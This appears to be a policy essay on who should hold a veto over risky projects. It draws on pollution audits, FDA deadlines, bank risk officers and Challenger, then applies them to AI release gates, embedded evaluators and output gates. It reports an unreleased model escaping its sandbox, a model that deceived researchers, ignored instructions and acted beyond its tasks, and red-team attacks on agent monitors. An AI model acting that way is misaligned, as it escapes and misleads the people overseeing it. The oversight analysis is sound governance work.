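In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure what the plant released into water and air. The state regulator could close a plant that broke the limits and strike off an auditor who cheated. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

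These safeguards did little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and assigned them auditors at random, so these plants could no longer pick their own. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most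 accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also visited some of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors there reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80 percent.

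Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. They reported fewer readings within the limits at the plants where the pool paid them, so the change did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. Part of this drop comes from a few extreme readings at plants under the old system, and capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because plants cleaned up when they expected the regulator to act on an honest report, and it seldom acted on small violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half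 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once, so they could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, but every plant in the new system got that change at the same time. The four changes probably depend on one another. A plant that cannot choose its auditor can still bribe one if nobody repeats the measurements, and an auditor who is paid more but never checked can take the money without reporting more accurately. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges that repeated the measurements might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

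Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that supports the point about payment. Both agencies rated the same companies, but those companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

The regulator, not the auditors, held the veto both before and after the Gujarat experiment. The experiment improved the information the regulator received. For NASA or Boeing, it is therefore most relevant to the people who supply the facts, such as the trusted agents and the delegated engineers. It gives a strong reason not to let the program or company choose and pay them.

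### Drug reviews and their deadlines

Reviewers at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide whether a company may sell a new drug, and they do not work for the company. Before 1992 they had no deadline for most of their decisions. That year Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and the agency promised to decide most applications within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. A 1997 law cut the 12-month limit to ten. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. In the earlier notation, Congress raised *t*, the reviewers' share of the cost of delay, and left the veto where it was. The NRC's capped fees work similarly.

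In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems. By their count, 14 percent of these drugs later received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3 percent of the others.

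The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. An FDA official also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which would leave few others to compare them with. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, told CTV News that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one.

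Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had missed "four or five" black box warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent had a serious safety problem, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. The correction reduced the ratio between these rates from nearly five to one to three to one. It could change again, because the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other.

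Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) revisited the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first showed that deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and approvals dropped sharply after the deadline passed. There was no such peak before 1992. When Congress shortened the deadline for ordinary drugs from 12 months to ten, the cluster of approvals moved to the tenth month, a shift that is hard to explain by anything about the drugs.

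They then examined 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. Both estimates are rough because these events are uncommon. Based on the standard errors, the first ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 8.7, and the second from about 1.5 to 32.

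Drugs approved just before the deadline may simply be harder cases, because easy applications get through early. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs with similar observable characteristics, but acknowledged that they could not rule out hidden differences. But their comparison group included drugs that ran past the deadline, which should be the hardest cases.

The researchers suspected that deadlines harmed the end of the review, when officials settle a drug's warnings. FDA staff had complained to government inspectors in 2003 about rushing to finish drug labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before the FDA's outside advisers. The researchers studied only approved drugs, so they could not test Woodcock's claim that reviewers refused approval whenever they had doubts.

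None of this shows that the deadlines did more harm than good. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and patients got useful drugs sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have been beneficial overall. But the evidence suggests that moving a veto outside a company is not enough if the new holder is also penalized for delay.

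### Risk officers in banks

Bank traders can earn bonuses from bets that usually pay off but occasionally lose huge sums, so many banks appoint a chief risk officer to restrain them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks that gave this officer more standing had smaller losses. They studied 72 American bank holding companies that held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007.

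Ellul and Yerramilli scored each bank every year from 1994 to 2009. The score depended on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also depended on the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether any independent member had worked in finance. They measured danger as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. For the typical bank, that average was 4.7 percent.

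Banks that scored one standard deviation higher had a loss figure 5 to 13 percent lower the next year, depending on the statistical method. That would reduce a 4.7 percent loss to between 4.1 and 4.4 percent. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities behind the crisis, but that link disappeared after a fuller adjustment for bank size.

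Cautious banks may both appoint strong risk officers and make safer bets, so the officers may not be the reason those banks are safer. Ellul and Yerramilli found a sign of this. Banks that did worst in the 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk management afterward and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. The link between strong risk management and lower risk held when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. After using other statistical methods as well, they concluded that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not entirely explain the link, but they still thought it very difficult to separate cause from effect.

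The score also measures something different from what the Gujarat experiment changed. The bank chooses the risk officer and pays the salary, and a higher salary raises the score. A well-paid officer may be harder for traders to ignore but also has more to lose by annoying the chief executive. Boeing's delegated engineers also had something to lose by annoying their managers, but they lacked the officer's standing.

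### When everyone shares the same idea of normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that explanations based on conflicts of interest missed much of what happened before the accident. In her account, the managers had not knowingly traded safety for schedule. They and their engineers had gone through what she called the normalization of deviance, in which a group sees something its design did not predict, studies it, finds a reason to accept it, and treats it as normal the next time. The accepted damage then becomes the standard for judging worse damage. Engineers who opposed the final launch had accepted O-ring erosion on earlier flights.

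If Vaughan is right, moving the veto to a separate office may change little, because the office's staff will often have trained in the same places and read the same reports as the schedule owners. Case histories support her. NASA's safety staff hardly spoke up about Columbia's foam strike, and the NRC, though a separate agency, let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep running.

The Challenger record fits both explanations, at different times. Mulloy had a technical reason for his waivers and nobody needed to threaten him to get them, which looks like Vaughan's process. But a conflict of interest is a much better explanation of why Thiokol reversed its recommendation in about half an hour, with no new data, after an important customer objected.

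The Gujarat experiment cannot settle the argument, because many of the auditors there knew that they had not taken the measurements. Changing who paid them could make them report what they found, but it could not have corrected a mistaken belief that everyone held sincerely.

Gujarat had a protection against normalization that Thiokol lacked. Its limit on particles stayed at 150 milligrams per cubic meter however many plants exceeded it, whereas Thiokol based its limit for O-ring damage partly on damage it had already seen. An independent office can help by setting limits before the data arrive and not accepting earlier safe landings as a reason to raise them. It can also bring in people who did not take part in the earlier decisions. In 2006, for example, a safety panel at Marshall noticed that the limit on lost foam reflected what the factory could achieve, not what the Shuttle could survive.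 No experiment has tested how often newcomers see what insiders miss, so this answer rests on such examples.

### Information from the people being checked

An outside authority also has to learn about a problem before it can veto anything. Vaughan described this difficulty in a 1990 article about NASA's safety regulators. The internal regulators knew the program but depended on NASA for their jobs and budgets, while the outside panel was more independent but relied on NASA for information. The FAA had the same difficulty when its specialists learned about MCAS in fragments, and the MIT analysts saw it in NASA's use of trusted agents. Ellul and Yerramilli suggest that even a skilled risk team might fail because traders can change a bank's position faster than the team can follow.

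In Gujarat, colleges repeated some of the auditors' measurements. The auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. The colleges came unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places, often enough for the auditors to expect a check. There is also tentative evidence that after the colleges visited one of an auditor's clients under the old system, the auditor's other reports under that system became more accurate.

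Duflo and colleagues estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, though they stressed that the benefit estimate was tentative. Repeating a rocket motor firing or an airplane software test costs far more. In those cases, the outsider can fund a few tests of its choice with money the program cannot withdraw, and watch the program run the rest. But repeating measurements only helps with questions somebody has thought to ask, and nobody at the NRC thought to look for a cavity at Davis-Besse.

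### Somebody else's job

A separate safety office may also lead managers to think that safety is no longer their responsibility. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found signs of this at 157 large American banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks that appointed chief risk officers later held more of the new and complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

They proposed two explanations. Having an expert in charge of risk may have made other managers feel free to take more of it. The experts also aimed to earn the highest return for a given amount of risk, and they saw derivatives as a way to do so. In an American Sociological Association press release, lead author Kim Pernell said that risk officers used derivatives to bring risk "up to the edge of allowable limits." Pernell told the University of Toronto that banks had expected the new officers to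 reduce risky behavior, but that the appointments increased it.

This seems to contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, but the two studies measured different things. Pernell and colleagues measured derivatives holdings and whether a bank had appointed a risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli measured losses on bad days and how much standing the officer had. By 2008 every bank in their sample had a risk officer, so the title alone could not explain why some did better than others. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with larger derivatives businesses had higher scores.

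Both results could be true if a risk officer with little standing reassures managers without restraining them. Both could also reflect the kinds of bank that appoint risk officers, because neither group of researchers could assign the officers at random.

When their auditors became more independent, the Gujarat plants still faced the penalties and did not become less careful, and the worst polluters released less pollution. This suggests keeping the schedule owner responsible for the result even when someone else holds the veto, as NASA's handbook and SUBSAFE both do. Nobody has measured whether managers under such rules take more care than managers who can point to a safety office's approval.

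### The power to refuse

None of these researchers compared checkers who can refuse approval with checkers who can only report. The auditors in Gujarat only reported, the FDA's reviewers could refuse approval throughout, and the bank score does not show whether a risk officer could block a trade. The quality of the evidence therefore varies widely from one feature of an independent authority to another.

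| Feature | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The party being checked does not choose or pay the checker | Randomized experiment in Gujarat | The change came with repeat measurements and higher pay |
| The reviewer does not pay for delay | Drugs approved near deadlines | Not randomized, with disputed data |
| The risk officer has high rank and the board pays attention | 72 American banks | Cautious banks may choose both |
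| The checker can refuse as well as report | Challenger and SUBSAFE | No comparison group |
| Somebody without a deadline hears the final appeal | STS-121, where the Administrator had one | A single case, and the flight landed safely |

Case histories can still show how a decision went wrong. Leon Ray's unanswered warning about the booster joint is firm evidence that a correct finding can have no effect if the person who made it has no power.

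Such cases are much weaker evidence about how often a veto would help. Investigators write long reports about accidents, but a refusal that prevents an accident leaves them nothing to investigate, so the best-documented cases are those in which nobody stopped the work. Starliner is a partial exception, because NASA brought the capsule back without its crew and could watch it come down.

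## Who can stop the release of an AI model today?

One refusal made the news on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it was holding back its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

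The release gate is the decision on whether a company deploys an AI model at all. OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini) each make this decision for their own models. Their leaders also have to keep up with the other two companies, so the people who decide usually have a schedule to meet.

### Who decides at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. Staff test a model and report on what it can do and how well the safeguards work. A Safety Advisory Group reads the reports, estimates the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk.

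OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes final decisions for the group. The group may consult outside experts but does not have to. The framework says that leaders can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'." Unlike a NASA technical authority's refusal to concur, the group's objection does not hold up a release.

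The group also recommends changes to the framework, and the leaders decide whether to make them. One office therefore controls the requirements, the exceptions, the risk acceptance and the launch date, the combination the Columbia board criticized in the Shuttle program. The arrangement does make one person clearly responsible, and a committee that could stall every launch might become as cautious as Griffin feared at NASA. However, Griffin's advisers could appeal, and the group cannot.

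In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California and European rules. In it, the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. It also says it has treated some models as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to launch. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable. The American military's safety standard is circular in the same way, since it defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate official accepts.

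### The committee above the chief executive

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change in return for concessions. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the original plan, counts 20 of them.

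The most important concession for the release gate is that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product, according to a statement by the Delaware attorney general reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The foundation also appoints and removes the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires those directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is an attempt to take the shareholders' losses out of *D*, the cost of delay.

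On paper, this is the strongest veto over a release at any of the three companies, but its independence depends on who sits on the committee. When the new structure began, the foundation and the company had the same directors except for Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee and sat only on the foundation's board, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board (Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). The second director does not have to be on the committee, so every member except the chair could still be a director of the company seeking the release.

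The committee also has to know about a problem before it can stop a release. It can demand reports and review decisions, but the decision rules in the *Preparedness Framework* do not require the chief executive to tell it when the advisory group has objected. NASA's top managers could have stopped the Challenger launch, but nobody told them about Thiokol's objection. In 2025, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra does not rebut his criticism, since the public explanation came from a company executive.

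### Anthropic and its promise to pause

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, two people made the final decision: the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who also worked for the company. Before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. Neither body had a formal vote on individual models. A worried trustee would have had to persuade the directors to press or replace the chief executive, which would probably take longer than a launch.

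Anthropic had also bound its own leaders in advance by promising to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors were "blazing ahead." In the revised policy, Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that if careful developers pause while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful ones will set the pace.

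In the first section's hypothetical case, waiting meant losing 5 to prevent an expected loss of 10 (a 0.01 chance of losing 1,000), so it was worth it. But if rivals will soon release similar models that create a 0.006 chance of the same accident whatever Anthropic does, waiting prevents an expected loss of only 4, so by this argument Anthropic should go ahead.

Every developer can reason this way about the others, so all of them may go ahead even though each would rather that everyone stopped. The result also depends on the 0.006, which the company has to estimate and has a commercial reason to overestimate. An unconditional promise is valuable because nobody can argue it away under pressure, much as Japan's fixed 40-year limit did not depend on the judgment of hurried officials. *Time* reported that Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its own leaders believed both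 that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

OpenAI's framework gives the company similar latitude by focusing on "marginal risk," the danger a model adds to what other available systems already make possible.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* requires developers to write a safety case for any model that reaches a "critical capability level," meaning that it could cause severe harm without extra protection. A safety case is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may make the model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. Examples of such bodies in the February 2025 edition included DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council.

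Google's rule is better than OpenAI's in one respect, because an internal body has to approve the launch as well as advise on it. But the council members work for Google, which can reassign them. Google has no equivalent of OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust, so the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, who is responsible for getting Gemini to market, would presumably settle any unresolved dispute.

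### OpenAI's year of tests

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The pause covered its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, according to *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026). The company also began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*.

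A release gate could not have prevented the escape, because nobody was releasing the model. OpenAI has since put a gate earlier in the process. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes a mandatory test of a model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, before wide use inside the company. OpenAI introduced the test for GPT-6 Astra, which was also the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* bases that rating on the model's ability, with the right tools, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

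The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whether the team still exists matters because the advisory group depends on other people's reports. NASA's safety office signed launch certificates for years without enough analysts to check them.

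*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in testing, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Some outlets described a delay and others a cancellation. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026), and in November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

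OpenAI deserves credit for this decision. Its researchers raised concerns, its leaders gave up a planned launch, and the company publicly explained why. The decision must have rested largely on judgment, because OpenAI had no firm threshold to cite. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* calls its risk levels for loss of control, other than those for self-improvement, "exploratory." In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

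The case is weaker evidence about what happens when safety staff and leaders disagree, because here they seem to have agreed. The delay was also a fairly small setback for OpenAI, which had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and had a replacement for GPT-6.1 ready by November. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies were under pressure to show that they were accountable. A harder test would be a model that OpenAI needed to match a rival and that the chief executive wanted to release despite the advisory group's opposition.

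On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

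Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and it may have evidence it cannot publish. But the three also said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could happen whoever is right. Employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute partly about METR will be more careful about what they tell METR. They depend on their employer for their jobs, as Boeing's delegated engineers did.

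### Assessors inside the companies

Outside groups used to test a model shortly before its release, often for a few weeks and through the same kind of connection that customers use. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues against relying on such tests because severe risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone. And a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

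The older arrangements also limited what testers could publish. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies let METR study their most capable internal models and approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR accepts no payment for its assessments (*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*), but companies supply access and computing.

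Anthropic has gone further than this. In an earlier exercise, someone from METR worked inside the company and attacked the systems that monitor its AI agents. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since patched some of them, and none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic got the full 26-page report, while only some METR staff saw even a redacted version. In a separate review, METR (2026) read the unredacted risk report and judged whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. This is a useful safeguard because readers who cannot see a redacted passage can at least learn whether an independent reviewer thought it should stay secret.

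In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The access is similar, but bank examiners have more authority because they work for a government agency that can issue orders to the bank, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them.

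Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models subvert their developers' controls, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
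- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehavior that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member involved and decides on each request for further access. It sees the report before publication and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce controls the rest of the text and will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access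 is not comparable to an employee's.

In the IEEE standard's terms, Transluce is technically independent and mostly financially independent, but only partly managerially independent, because OpenAI controls what it can see. OpenAI also chose its own assessors, a practice that the Gujarat experiment removed. Goodfire's independence is the hardest to judge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

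OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, so it cannot warn the public about a model before its release. But it can warn the Safety and Security Committee, which will get the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce may also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because it gives the one body that can overrule the chief executive information that does not go through him.

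The rules are stricter for information from employees. According to the Apollo statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. These terms protect OpenAI from rumor, but they also give it some control over the kind of evidence that exposed undue pressure at Boeing.

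NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had pledged. Mowshowitz agrees but is glad that OpenAI is running it at all, with credible partners and without being forced to. A six-week pilot is a reasonable start if broader access follows, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

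### What the law allows

No public body in the United States licenses AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements, and Lehane concedes that the leading companies "largely set their own rules." OpenAI's testing agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain are voluntary (*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025).

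The federal government can still influence a release without a statute. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, because of security concerns (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). A company that sells to the government and wants its goodwill has reason to agree. But an informal request has no published standard, no written finding and no right of appeal. Officials could use the same pressure to speed up a release.

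Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This gives some legal force to OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model above acceptable risk, but the state can act only after a violation, and OpenAI can rewrite the promise. OpenAI sends material changes to its framework to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and must publish its reasons within 30 days.

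The California law also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone at the company with power to act. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's.

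The European Union comes closest to having a government veto. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover the most capable general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and a withdrawal in Europe would not stop a release elsewhere.

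| Who | Advise | Delay | Publish | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Makes the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Yes | Yes | No stated duty to | Yes |
| Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer (2025 policy) | Make the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's internal councils (2025 framework) | Yes | Yes, for models at a critical level | Google decides | Yes, for models at a critical level |
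| Assessors inside OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes, subject to redactions and delays | No |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes, subject to narrow redactions | No |
| U.S. government | Yes | By request | Yes | No general power |
| California's attorney general | No formal role | No | Yes | No, but can seek penalties afterward |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, within the EU | Yes | Yes, within the EU |

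The advisory group and the outside assessors know the most about a model's faults, but they cannot delay its release. OpenAI could change that without giving either of them a veto. It could agree to hold a launch when its advisory group or an embedded assessor objects in writing, until the Safety and Security Committee has heard the objector in person. With a deadline of perhaps two weeks for the hearing, a baseless objection would delay a launch by two weeks at most, and most launches would not be delayed. NASA's formal dissent procedure has no such hold.

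## How could an AI output gate be owned by someone its users cannot overrule?

A company decides once whether to release an AI model, but once released, the model may take thousands of actions a day, such as changing code, sending messages or moving money. The people who approved the release cannot examine each one. An output gate checks each output or action an AI system proposes, and passes or blocks it before it takes effect. The teams that run the system want its work finished, so they are the schedule owners here. If they can also change the gate, it will block only what they are willing to have blocked.

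### Where the idea comes from

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an ambitious version of an output gate with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states in writing what the gate must check for, and in this version it is also mathematical. A verifier must produce a proof that the system or its output meets the specification in the world model, or at least an upper limit on the chance that it does not. Nobody has to understand how the AI system works inside. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, and that is short enough for people to read.

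The proof applies to the world model, which may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed probability of safety over a 10,000-step task is only about 37 percent.

Dalrymple was also directing a program at ARIA, a British research funding agency, to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such a "gatekeeper." In November 2025 Dalrymple canceled a competition to fund a specialized AI team because ordinary frontier models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In the program's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had "become less likely." The program now puts more money into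 open tools for producing verified software. Without an international gatekeeper, each organization that uses AI agents has to decide who owns its gate.

### Six parts that need owners

"Owning the gate" can mean controlling any of six parts. Most of them match a function that the Columbia board's recommendation R7.5-1 would give to an independent authority.

| Part | What its owner decides | Nearest function on the board's list |
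|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the gate must check for | Writing the technical standards, and analyzing hazards across the whole vehicle |
| Checker | Which program or person applies the specification | Verifying readiness independently, and recertifying old equipment |
| Threshold | How sure the checker must be before an action passes | Part of the technical standards |
| Exception path | Who may let a blocked action through | Sole authority over waivers |
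| Log | What the gate records, and which entries count as incidents | Deciding what is an anomalous event |
| Off switch | Who may stop the AI system, and who may turn off the gate | None |

A delivery team that controls any one of these can weaken the gate without touching the others. Changing the threshold is probably the easiest way to do it. Suppose a checker estimates the chance that an action will cause serious harm and passes anything below one in 100,000. If 10,000 actions a day sit near that limit, they will cause about one serious accident every ten days. If the team moves the limit to one in 10,000 and the same number of actions sit near it, they will cause about one a day, and nobody will have had to grant a waiver for any of them.

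Ownership of the log matters for the same reason the label "in-flight anomaly" mattered at NASA. If the delivery team owns the log, it can file a blocked database deletion as a false alarm, and nobody will ask why the AI system tried it. The checker also needs recertification, because one tested against last year's model may miss mistakes that this year's model makes.

The AI system and its output gate should have separate off switches. Almost anyone should be able to stop the system, since a mistaken stop usually wastes only time. Turning off the gate while the system keeps running waives every rule at once, so only the gate's owner should be able to do it.

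### How to waive a proof

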